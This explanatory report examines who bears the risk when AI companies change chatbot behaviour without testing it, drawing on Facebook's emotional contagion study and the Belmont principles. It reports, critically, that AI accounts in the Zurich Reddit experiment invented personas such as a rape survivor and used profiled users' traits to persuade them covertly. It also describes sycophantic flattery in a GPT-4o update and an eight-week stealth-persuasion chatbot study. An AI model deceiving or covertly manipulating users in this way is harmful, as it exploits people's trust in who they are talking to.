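# Which Users Should Bear the Risk of Untested Changes in AI Model Behavior

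## How a change in model behavior reaches users, and who meets it first

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude consists of a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to write replies, and the software around it. The companies that run chatbots keep changing both parts after release. Some changes give the model new abilities, while others affect only its behavior, or personality, meaning how it habitually responds, including its tone, warmth, agreeableness, caution and effort. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

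No one can predict everything a change in a model's behavior will do to users, so some users encounter the change before anyone has measured its effects on them. In this report, a change is untested until someone has measured those effects, even if the model has passed other tests. The company decides, deliberately or by habit, which users get the change first. They may be a random sample, volunteers, its own staff, subscribers, free users, or residents of one country.

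### Changes without a new product

The most thorough way to change a chatbot's behavior is to train the existing model further and serve the result under the old name. On March 16, 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" and announced the change in one sentence in its *Model Release Notes*. Sometimes the company cannot describe a change much better than its users can. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not tell them exactly how the replies differed, because research on measuring and communicating such differences was unfinished.

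A company can also change a model's behavior without training, by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions it places ahead of every conversation. OpenAI used a new system prompt in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Anthropic's *System prompts* page publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, the one used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish.

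Companies can also change model behavior through default settings, such as how long many models think before answering. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying users preferred faster replies. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake and didn't restore it until February 4, so people who had asked for longer thinking got less of it than before for more than three weeks.

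Finally, software can route a message to a different model from the one the user picked. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI was sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. On October 3, it began sending them to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead. ChatGPT would name the model in use if the user asked. A company can also move users to a different model when it retires the one they were using. In March 2026, old conversations with GPT-5.1 continued on its successors.

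Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes in model behavior by where they occur: in the model, in the system around it (prompts, filters, routing), or at the surface, where a chatbot and the developers' version of the same model can differ. They call a change silent if it materially affects behavior and the provider does not disclose it. OpenAI logs many of its changes, so those are not silent. But of the seven providers in the study that run both a chatbot and an API (the interface developers use to connect their software to a model), none disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using at a given time, so ordinary users cannot check which version they are using.

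Developers are better placed, because all nine providers in the study offered versioned names through their APIs. If a name refers to one fixed version, customers can stay on that version until they choose to move, which is called version pinning. Other names are pointers that the provider can redirect. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, put ten documented releases behind the single name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. Such changes can have a large effect on behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one API name, two months apart. Over long conversations, the ratio between harmful and helpful behavior had flipped by the second test. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts such changes with ordinary software, where customers test a new version of a component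 before deciding whether to adopt it.

### The order of release

A careful release passes through several stages, though companies skip or merge them.

| Stage | Who meets the change | Do they know? | Can they leave? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluation | Nobody; the company runs stored prompts | – | – |
| Staff use | Employees | Yes | In principle |
| Outside testers or opt-in preview | People who asked for the early version | Yes | Yes, by switching back |
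| Small A/B test | A random sample of users | Usually not | Only by giving up the product |
| Staged rollout | A growing share of users, or one group after another | If they read the announcement | Some paying customers can |
| General release | Everyone | If they read the announcement | Some paying customers can, for a time |

Offline evaluation exposes no one to the new replies, but testers tend to choose prompts that are difficult, severe or adversarial. OpenAI researchers explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that such situations seldom come up in actual use. Their alternative, outlined in OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, is to take recent conversations, delete the old model's reply, have the candidate model write a new one, and count the faults. The researchers tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's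 *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*; for GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before looking at any real usage data. The simulation predicted the rates of misbehavior substantially better than the methods they compared it with, at least for faults whose frequency had changed by half or more. It is probably the best substitute for live users that a company has. However, the person who wrote the original message never reads the new reply, so the method cannot show what they would have believed or done after reading it.

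Employees read the replies and know they are testing, but they may not be testing the version the public uses. After users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the company promised in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) that more of its staff would use the exact public version instead of the one it uses to test new features. Staff also resemble one another more than members of the public do, and they include no young teenagers.

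An opt-in preview extends a change to users who have chosen to try it early. OpenAI first offered GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a "research preview" for Pro subscribers, telling them it was still exploring what the model could do. After problems with GPT-4o that spring, it planned another opt-in stage, an "alpha", for some updates. But the person who opts in is not always the person who uses the model. 9to5Mac reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the model was off in business workspaces until an administrator enabled it. This protects the firm from an unexpected change, but its employees have to accept the administrator's decision.

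In an A/B test, the company assigns some users at random to the new version without asking for their consent, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares what the two groups do. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. Users asked to choose between two replies can tell that some comparison is under way, but those whose ordinary replies come from the new version have no such clue. The method is central enough to OpenAI's business that the company bought Statsig, which makes tools for such tests, in September 2025 (Bowden, 2025, *OpenAI Acquires Statsig, Names Its Founder CTO of Applications*).

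A staged rollout gives a change to a growing share of users. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a design that moves from 1 percent of users to 5, 20 and 50 percent. Software checks the results every hour and reverses the rollout if some measure gets significantly worse. Otherwise, the next stage begins the following day.

Companies also stage releases by type of customer rather than at random. When GPT-5.5 Instant replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, all users got the model, but its enhanced personalization went first to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, with free users and businesses to follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Paying users could keep the previous model for three months. In August 2026, OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers under its existing name,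 left the version in its work and coding products unchanged, and moved free users to a different model, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Release notes* list Pro subscribers aged 18 or older in the United States as the first users of a payment feature that November. Subscription tier, age and country thus already determine who goes first, whether or not anyone chose them with risk in mind.

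### What "untested" can mean

A company and its critics can disagree about whether the company tested a change and both be telling the truth, usually because they have different failures in mind.

In the plainest case, nobody checked for the property that later caused harm. Before April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the facts or their own interests. Passing tests in mathematics, coding and safety could not make up for the missing test.

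In other cases the company checks the right property, but only offline. Anthropic measured what would happen if Claude Code's default effort went from high to medium, and found slightly less intelligence and much shorter waits. The tradeoff looked good until people worked with the new default, and the company reversed the change about a month later. The measurement may have been accurate, but it didn't show how much the loss of intelligence would matter to users.

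A live test's failure is hardest to notice when its measures cannot show the harm. Someone flattered into a bad decision may well give the reply a thumbs up. A test can also be too small to detect rare harms. If a change seriously harms one user in 10,000, a test on 10,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including no one who is harmed, and a single harmed person would barely affect the average. At the same rate, the change would harm 100,000 of the billion people who, by OpenAI's count, use ChatGPT each week. A small test that finds no harm is therefore good evidence against common harms that show up in clicks and ratings, but weak evidence against rare or slow ones.

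### How much risk, and whose

Engineers have a developed answer to the question of how much risk a release may impose in total. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe the one in use at LinkedIn, the professional network, which was then running more than 5,000 experiments a year. They define the risk of giving a change to a share *q* of users as

R(q) = |δ| × g(r) × h(q)

The risk R of a change is δ × g(r) × h(q). Here δ is the relative difference in some measure between users with the change and users without it, r is the proportion of traffic that the change can affect, and q is the share of users who receive it. The functions g and h return r and q, or a set minimum if that is higher. The company raises q through 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 percent as long as R stays under the limit it has set for that measure. For example, suppose a change affects all traffic and lowers a measure by 2 percent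 among users who receive it. At a 5 percent share, if the minimums are no higher than r and q, the risk is 0.02 × 1 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent.

When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments, the procedure stopped 29 percent of them before they reached half the users. Not all of those changes were bad, because the procedure counts large movements in either direction. They also point out that a smaller test can do more harm than a larger one, because a comparison is most precise when half the users are on each side. A fault that costs 1 percent of revenue can go undetected for two weeks when 10 percent of users have the change, and it does more damage in that time than in the two days it would take to detect at 50 percent.

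But the formula doesn't account for who the 5 percent are. If δ is the same, R is 0.1 percent whether the group is a random sample, everyone in one country or only teenagers. The minimums give individuals some protection, since they stop a very harmful change from counting as safe merely because it reaches few people, and LinkedIn's system raises an alert when a change affects different groups differently. Neither feature determines how to share the remaining risk. A company could keep every release within its limit and still expose the same people first every time.

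### The Belmont principles

Medical researchers faced both questions earlier. The Belmont Report (1979), written by a US national commission on research with human subjects, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to. In practice it requires informed consent, which means that subjects receive the relevant information, understand it, and agree without coercion or undue influence. Beneficence means doing no harm, while maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. The commission recognized that finding out what is harmful may itself expose people to harm. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits.

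LinkedIn's formula belongs with beneficence, but the choice of a first cohort, the group that receives a new version before others do, is a matter of justice. The commission noted that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries poor ward patients bore most of the burden of medical research, while private patients got most of the improved care. It warned against choosing subjects "simply because of their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability" when the problem under study gives no reason to choose them. It also held that some classes of subjects should be chosen before others, such as "adults before children." Where research carries risk and offers no treatment, people with fewer burdens should come first, unless the research concerns the condition that burdens the others. On this view, selecting individuals fairly is not enough if the overall pattern still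 puts the risk on a group that is already badly off.

The commission wrote its guidance for research, and people dispute whether a product change counts as research. It defined research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge, and US research rules use similar wording. An A/B test does test a hypothesis on randomly assigned people, but a company can reply that it only wants to know which version of one product to ship. Yet the change does not fit the commission's other category, practice, which covers measures designed solely for the well-being of a particular patient or client and reasonably likely to succeed. Launching a change to everyone without measuring anything would most clearly fall outside the definition of research, although it exposes the most people. In medicine, the commission said that a new procedure is not research merely because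 it is untried, but that a radically new one should become the object of formal research early on. In a footnote, it declined to set any policy on social experimentation and left the problem to a successor body.

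## Facebook's emotional contagion experiment and the dispute over consent

The best-known dispute over testing on users without asking them is about a Facebook experiment. For one week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from hundreds of thousands of people to see whether their own writing would change. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock were at Cornell University at the time of the study. Emotional contagion means that people take on others' emotions without being aware of it. Psychologists had demonstrated it in laboratories, but no experiment had shown that it could happen without direct contact between people.

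### How the experiment worked

Facebook users see their friends' posts mainly through the News Feed, a ranked selection, because friends write more than anyone has time to read. Software labeled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the matching list in a word-counting program. Facebook then ran two parallel experiments, withholding positive posts from one group and negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. An omitted post could still appear the next time the user loaded the feed, and it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Private messages were unaffected.

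Seeing fewer posts of any kind might change what people write, so each experiment had its own control group, whose members lost a similar share of posts at random. The shares differed because 46.8 percent of posts contained positive words and only 22.4 percent contained negative ones. Someone who lost 10 percent of positive posts lost about 4.68 percent of all posts, so the right comparison was with someone who lost the same share at random. For negative posts the figure was 2.24 percent.

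The researchers counted the emotional words in the users' own status updates that week, more than 3 million posts. The table compares each group with its control group. Changes in emotional words are in percentage points of all the words people wrote.

| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words | Total words written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | −0.1 | +0.04 | 96.7% of control |
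| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 | 99.7% of control |

A change of 0.1 percentage points is one word in a thousand. In standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing effects, the shifts ranged from 0.001 to 0.02. All four were in the direction expected from emotional contagion.

Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through text alone, but they measured only the words people used. People may write less cheerfully because they feel worse or because cheerfulness seems out of place in that week's feed. The researchers noted that simple mimicry can't explain everything, since people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. But people may still have adjusted their tone to suit the posts they saw without feeling any different.

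### A small average and a very large audience

After the outcry, Kramer apologized for any anxiety the study had caused but maintained that its effect on users was minimal, as Gorton (2014) reported in *Facebook apologises for 'emotionally manipulative' study*. In the paper, he and his colleagues had argued that even the smallest shift was important because it would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. They also argued that the finding mattered for public health because emotions affect physical health.

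Both claims can be true. A change of one word in a thousand is negligible for the average user, but it can still add up to a great many words on a platform with a billion users. Neither claim addresses the people who reacted worst. Positive words made up about 5 percent of what people in the study wrote. That average would fall by about 0.1 percentage points if everyone used slightly fewer of them, or if one person in fifty stopped using them altogether and nobody else changed. The paper reports averages, so readers can't use it to tell these cases apart.

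The word counts also cover only about 620,000 of the 689,003 people in the experiment, because the researchers included only those who posted at least one status update during the week. The other 68,000 or so apparently posted nothing. Most of them probably just weren't in the habit, but they would include anyone who felt bad enough to stop posting, and those are some of the people it would be most important to know about. Among the people who were counted, those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 percent fewer words on average. Most companies would not ignore a much smaller relative drop in daily use.

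### Random selection without screening

Facebook chose its subjects at random by user ID from people who viewed the site in English, presumably because the word lists were in English. It did not single out any group for being poor, easy to reach or unlikely to complain. The design therefore does rather well on the Belmont Report's principle of justice, and better than many product launches that start with whichever customers are convenient.

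Random selection also includes people whom a cautious researcher would leave out. The paper mentions no screening for age, depression or anything else that might make a week of gloomier posts risky. If one user in twenty was depressed at the time, the group that saw fewer positive posts would have included about 8,600 depressed people. The privacy activist Lauren Weinstein wondered on Twitter whether the experiment had killed anyone, as quoted in *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry* (The New York Times, 2014). Nobody has produced evidence that it did, but the researchers had no way of finding out because they measured only the words in users' posts.

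Facebook acknowledged that the study may have included minors, according to a letter that James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland Carey School of Law, sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in July 2014. AcaWiki's summary of *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, a later article by Grimmelmann, states as fact that it did. Facebook's admission is weaker and gives no number, but a random sample of nearly 700,000 accounts would almost certainly include teenagers unless they were filtered out. US research rules generally require a parent's permission and the child's agreement, and Facebook sought neither.

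### The terms of service as consent

Kramer and colleagues dealt with consent in one sentence. They wrote that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy because software sorted the posts and no researcher read them, and that all users accept this policy when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research."

Facebook's policy did not contain the word "research" in January 2012, when the experiment took place. Facebook added the word that May, in a clause on using data for internal operations, as Vincent (2014) reported in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*. Facebook responded that it had always asked permission to use people's information to provide and improve its services, whether or not the policy used that word.

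The reply has some force as a point about contracts, and the missing word is probably the least serious problem. Grimmelmann and Henry observed that both versions of the policy covered only what Facebook did with information about its users. Neither version mentioned altering what users saw to study their reactions, described any research or its risks, named a contact, or gave people a way to decline. A general clause in a 9,000-word policy falls well short of the Belmont Report's standard for informed consent.

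Some defenders of the experiment, including the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, thought most users already knew that Facebook was constantly manipulating their experience. Yarkoni withdrew the claim within days, conceding in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* (2014) that a surprisingly large number of people had been unaware of it. This matters for any company that relies on its terms of service for consent, because people who do not know that a practice exists cannot have agreed to it in any ethically meaningful sense.

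PNAS left the paper in print but published an *Editorial Expression of Concern*. In it, editor-in-chief Inder Verma defended the decision to publish, given the information the authors had provided, but wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

### How the experiment escaped ethics review

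The US rules that put the Belmont principles into practice are called the Common Rule, because fifteen federal agencies have adopted the same text. Researchers under the rule normally need informed consent from their subjects and advance approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs a study's risks against its benefits. But the rule covers only research that the federal government conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, plus any other research that an institution promises to treat the same way. Facebook paid for its own experiment and had made no such promise.

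Officials had known about this gap for years. In 2002, the Maryland Attorney General quoted a national bioethics commission's finding that an unknown amount of privately funded research was "completely unregulated under the federal system." President Clinton and a federal advisory committee had favored closing the gap. According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014), most experts thought that covering all research on people would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, especially since most of the added studies carried little risk.

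Cornell, unlike Facebook, had promised to apply the Common Rule to all its research on human subjects, whoever funded it. Its review board nevertheless decided that it did not need to review the study. In a statement reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, the university said that Hancock had seen only the results, not the data, and so was not directly engaged in human research. Cornell described its researchers' part as initial discussions, analysis of the results and help with writing the paper. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research, which is hard to reconcile with a minor role.

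The journal seems to have misunderstood what Cornell had decided. According to Retraction Watch, Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, told *The Atlantic* that the authors had mentioned Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset" in their letter. She took this to mean that someone had approved the original data collection. Facebook had no body that could have done so. A former member of its data science team, quoted by Grimmelmann and Henry, recalled that the team could run almost any test that did not annoy users. Each institution could thus assume that the other had considered the risk to the people in the experiment.

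An IRB might well have approved the study without requiring users' consent. The Common Rule allows a board to waive consent if the risk is minimal and the research would be impracticable otherwise. Users who knew that Facebook was hiding happy posts might have written differently. But in a review, someone outside the team would have had to ask about teenagers and depressed users, and could have required Facebook to tell the subjects afterward. Facebook still had not told them by September 2014, more than two and a half years after the experiment.

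### Grimmelmann's legal case

Grimmelmann and Henry asked the FTC to act against Facebook under consumer law, without claiming that the Common Rule bound the company. The privacy group EPIC filed its own complaint. The two professors argued that hiding research from users is deceptive if a reasonable person would want to know about it before deciding whether to use the service. They cited a survey of people who had heard of the study, 57 percent of whom would not have wanted someone they cared about to be in it. They also called the experiment unfair because users could not avoid it and got nothing from it. The unfairness claim is harder to make, since under FTC policy emotional impact alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

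The two professors then turned to state law. A 2002 Maryland statute applies the federal rules to all research on human subjects in the state, regardless of who funds it. MediaPost reported that the professors accused Facebook and the dating site OkCupid of violating the statute. OkCupid had told some pairs of users that they were good matches when its algorithm predicted the opposite. The University of Maryland's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?* reports that both companies denied wrongdoing.

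Techdirt, a technology news site, objected that enforcing the law in this way would make very basic product tests legally risky in every industry. This is probably overstated, because a company that compares two checkout pages for its own purposes can say that it is not doing research as the federal rules define it. But as the medical blog KevinMD (2014) noted, Facebook would have avoided the controversy had it manipulated users' emotions for purely internal reasons. It was exposed to criticism because it asked a general question and published the answer, even though the risk to users would have been the same if it had kept the work internal.

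Grimmelmann and Henry proposed that routine tests with minimal risk proceed as before, while an independent panel reviews research meant for publication and any test that involves psychological manipulation, deception, vulnerable groups or significant risk. The panel would therefore review many changes to a chatbot's warmth or agreeableness, even when the company doesn't intend to publish anything about them. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), Grimmelmann identified a more urgent problem, "IRB laundering," in which a regulated institution hands enough of the work to an unregulated one that nobody has to review it. He used Cornell's decision as an example of how easily that could happen.

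### boyd's objection

The researcher danah boyd thought that most accounts of the affair missed the point by tracing the anger to the lack of consent and outside review. In the Social Media Collective's *What does the Facebook experiment teach us?* (2014), she wrote that she had asked people why this study caused an outcry when Facebook's earlier experiments had not. They usually told her that emotional well-being is sacred or that research differs from marketing, and she found neither answer satisfying. Her later article, *Untangling research and practice*, argued that growing discomfort with "big data" had fueled the anger, and that people were upset about Facebook's underlying practices as well as the study. She proposed a form of ethics that does not distinguish between what companies do as research and what they do as business.

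Yarkoni's retraction supports her. Many people learned from news of the study that Facebook was altering their feeds at all, so some of their anger must have been about the altering itself. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, an analysis of the public argument, describes a similar mismatch. Defenders weighed the harms of such experiments against their benefits, while critics questioned whether anyone had the right to treat some people as scientists and others as subjects. Evidence that the effect was tiny addresses a complaint about harm but does not address the complaint about power.

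If boyd is right, a consent form would not have satisfied Facebook's critics, because people who declined would have gone back to a feed that the company was adjusting anyway. Consent could still matter, since a person can object both to the daily adjustments and to becoming a subject in a study of sadness, and asking permission would address the second objection fairly easily. But her argument does rule out treating an ordinary launch as harmless because nobody calls it research. Others drew a more comforting conclusion from the same comparison, that experiments are no worse than launches. An op-ed quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015) said the outrage rested on "a kind of moral illusion."

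### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview told its members that they too had been subjects in an experiment. On the forum, which is part of Reddit, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran accounts there that posted comments written entirely by AI models. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI, and the researchers admitted to breaking them. They told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

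The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder. iAfrica reported that a draft of the findings rated the accounts three to six times as persuasive as human commenters. That ratio deserves little weight because the researchers did not control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts, as the University of Melbourne's Pursuit pointed out in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program*.

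According to the moderators' announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), one model used the earlier posts of the person who had started a discussion to guess that person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Another model then used the guesses to write a personalized argument in reply. Some of the accounts also invented life stories. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counselor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In their instructions to the models, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The researchers read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was harmless, so they evidently approved the comments containing these invented stories.

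The choice of subjects looks more defensible than the comments, since people on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their views, and the researchers called the setting ethical for that reason. But those people had asked to hear from other humans, and the forum's rules promised that they would. Facebook had spread a small risk over a random sample of its English-language users, while the Zurich experiment put a more personal risk on a single community. It also affected members who never received an AI comment, because a forum for changing minds depends on people trusting that they are not talking to bots. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, asked whether people would still have that trust.

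Unlike Facebook's experiment, this one went before an ethics committee. The committee reviewed a project of four studies on reducing political polarization, one of which involved chatbots in online forums. It advised the researchers to inform participants and obey the platform's rules, according to Ho (2025) in the *Washington Post*, but they did neither. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the advice was not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for the project (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). According to the moderators, the committee had approved arguments based on general values, but the researchers switched to arguments based on personal profiles without consulting it again. They had relied on a provision for group applications, which lets a committee approve several studies before all the details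 are settled.

The university at first defended the project. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning but told the moderators that the study had yielded important insights, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Within days, Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. A data protection official told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

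### What had changed since 2014

In 2014 Facebook owned the platform it experimented on and could cite its own terms as permission. In the 2025 case, Reddit's terms favored the subjects, and Reddit had the standing and motive to enforce them. Facebook's paper remained in the journal with a note attached, while Zurich's was never published. The moderators had opposed publication because the expectation of publishing gives researchers a reason to intrude on other communities. But without it, the public learned less than it could have from an experiment whose risk people had already borne.

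The position of companies had changed much less. Eight years after the criticism of Facebook, The Hastings Center's *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent* described an experiment in which LinkedIn varied its "People You May Know" suggestions to study how they affected people's chances of finding jobs. According to the essay, the experiment involved 20 million users over five years. As a private company, LinkedIn still fell outside the Common Rule. This time a university board, at MIT, had approved the study, but nobody asked the users or told them afterward. The University of Zurich had a similar problem with oversight after approval. Its *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a faculty guide to ethics applications, allows group approvals only on the condition that no later change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes."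 Few companies that change a chatbot's behavior several times a year are subject to a rule like this.

Researchers have also found other ways to study the same questions, which weakens the claim that such experiments are necessary. Kramer co-wrote a study that used the weather and didn't require hiding anything from users. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and also that of their friends' posts in cities where it was dry. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness offline on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, which the subreddit's moderators held up as the more ethical design. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in preregistered experiments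 with 6,923 people and found the AI reliably more persuasive.

None of these methods shows what happens when a product people use every day quietly starts to behave differently. Kalla (2026) came closer in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Without telling them, he assigned 3,160 participants to different versions of a chatbot, one of which argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert effect is small, though larger than anything Facebook measured. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, it is equivalent to one percentage point, which would be ten million people among a billion users.

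## Why people object to experiments more than to untested launches

*Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us* (2015), an op-ed by the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and Christopher Chabris, called the outrage over Facebook's experiment a moral illusion. Meyer and Chabris wrote that when Facebook started, it gave people a new way to share their emotions without knowing how this would affect their moods. They asked why that launch had raised no ethical concerns when a test of its effects did. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) calls this reaction the "A/B illusion", in which people find it more suspicious to assign users at random to one of two versions than to give everyone one of those versions untested.

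The op-ed's main example is a company that adds to its employees' retirement savings. Some employees save too little to get the full benefit, and the chief executive suspects that a letter telling them what colleagues their age save would help. She could send the new letter to everyone or keep sending the old one, and nobody would call either decision an experiment. But savings rise and fall for many reasons, so to learn whether the new letter works, she has to send it to a random half of the employees and compare the two groups' savings. If she tells employees about the comparison in advance, they may behave differently.

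### The argument step by step

For two versions of a product, A and B, Meyer's reasoning comes to this:

1. The company may give version A to everyone without asking them first.
2. It may also give version B to everyone without asking them first.
3. Nobody knows which version is better for the users.
4. In an A/B test every user gets A or B, so no one gets anything that the company could not have given them anyway.
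5. Each user is as likely to get the better version as they would be if the company guessed on behalf of everyone.
6. The test is therefore no worse for users than giving either version to everyone.
7. The test can show which version is better for users, and the company will act on the result.
8. The test is therefore better than a guess, and leaving everyone on an untested version may be worse than testing.

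Suppose a product has a million users and one of its two versions would harm one user in a hundred. A company that guesses which version to launch has an even chance of harming 10,000 people or nobody, so it harms 5,000 on average. A test that gives each version to half the users also harms about 5,000. But after the test the company can move everyone to the harmless version, while a company that guessed wrong may never find out.

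The argument depends heavily on its first two premises. Someone who thinks companies should never impose untested changes without asking can accept the rest of the reasoning and conclude that launches are as bad as tests. Meyer accepts that this position is consistent. She also thinks there are some things companies should not do at all. If Facebook arranged its feed to swing an election, for instance, the right response would be to stop it rather than measure how well it worked.

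Meyer (2015), *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, limits the argument to low-risk tests of how a company's practices affect its own users, where asking for consent would spoil the results. James Grimmelmann had worried that readers would take the op-ed as permission to skip ethics review. Meyer replied that she favors outside review before such tests and telling people afterward, and that Facebook's researchers should have done both.

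### Evidence that people object to experiments

Public controversies are poor evidence of what people think about experiments, because people who don't mind them seldom say so. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) therefore ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine subjects from healthcare to poverty relief, and reported them in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*.

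In the first study, 413 people recruited online read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections from catheters by giving doctors a checklist of safety precautions. Some participants read that he would print the list on the back of every doctor's ID badge. Others read that he would hang it as a poster in every room where doctors inserted catheters. The rest read that he would run an experiment, assigning patients at random to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. Participants rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The badge averaged 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

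Some people who read about the experiment also learned that after a year the director would adopt whichever method had the higher survival rate. This made almost no difference to their ratings, here or across the six experiments where the researchers tried it. So people were not objecting merely because they thought the results would not be used.

In four of the experiments, the researchers sorted participants' explanations by type. Among people who read about a test, 24 percent complained about experimenting on people, for example by comparing the patients to guinea pigs. Only one of the 791 people who read about a policy made a similar complaint. Lack of consent or notice bothered 18 percent of those who read about a test and fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a policy, although in both cases patients would get an untested measure without anyone asking them.

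About one participant in ten assumed that the expert already knew what worked, or ought to know. To someone who believes this, running a test instead of simply launching looks like an admission of ignorance. Many chatbot users may believe something similar about AI companies, although OpenAI has admitted that it could not fully describe one of its own updates. Education doesn't seem to correct the assumption, since Meyer and colleagues found the same dislike of tests among people with science degrees and among clinicians at a large US health system.

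### Whether people dislike the test or what is in it

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2019). In their six studies, people who accepted both policies also accepted an experiment comparing them, even when it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When people found one of the policies unacceptable, they rejected the experiment too, but less strongly than the policy itself. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer who wants staff to exercise. People will accept a test of paying them to go to the gym, but not a test of fining those who don't go, because they object to the fine.

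The disagreement is partly statistical. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, imagine serving people a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 percent can't eat peanuts, 30 percent will object to each dessert, but 60 percent will object to a random choice between them, even though none of them dislikes experiments.

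The 2019 figures fit this explanation fairly well. In a scenario about retirement plans, two groups each judged a different policy, and 19.4 percent of each group objected. In a third group, 36.8 percent objected to the test. In all seven scenarios outside medical care, the share who objected to the test was about equal to or below the sum of the shares who objected to each policy. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated that people would have given whichever policy they liked less an average rating of 3.44, compared with an average of 3.48 for the tests.

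That left the hospital scenario and one about a doctor who randomly gives his patients one of two blood pressure drugs. Dietvorst and colleagues thought both were flawed. Only people who read about the hospital test knew that the director had two ways to save lives and was withholding one from each patient for no stated reason. In the drug scenario, only the doctor who ran a test seemed unsure how to treat his patients, and he might have been running an illegal trial.

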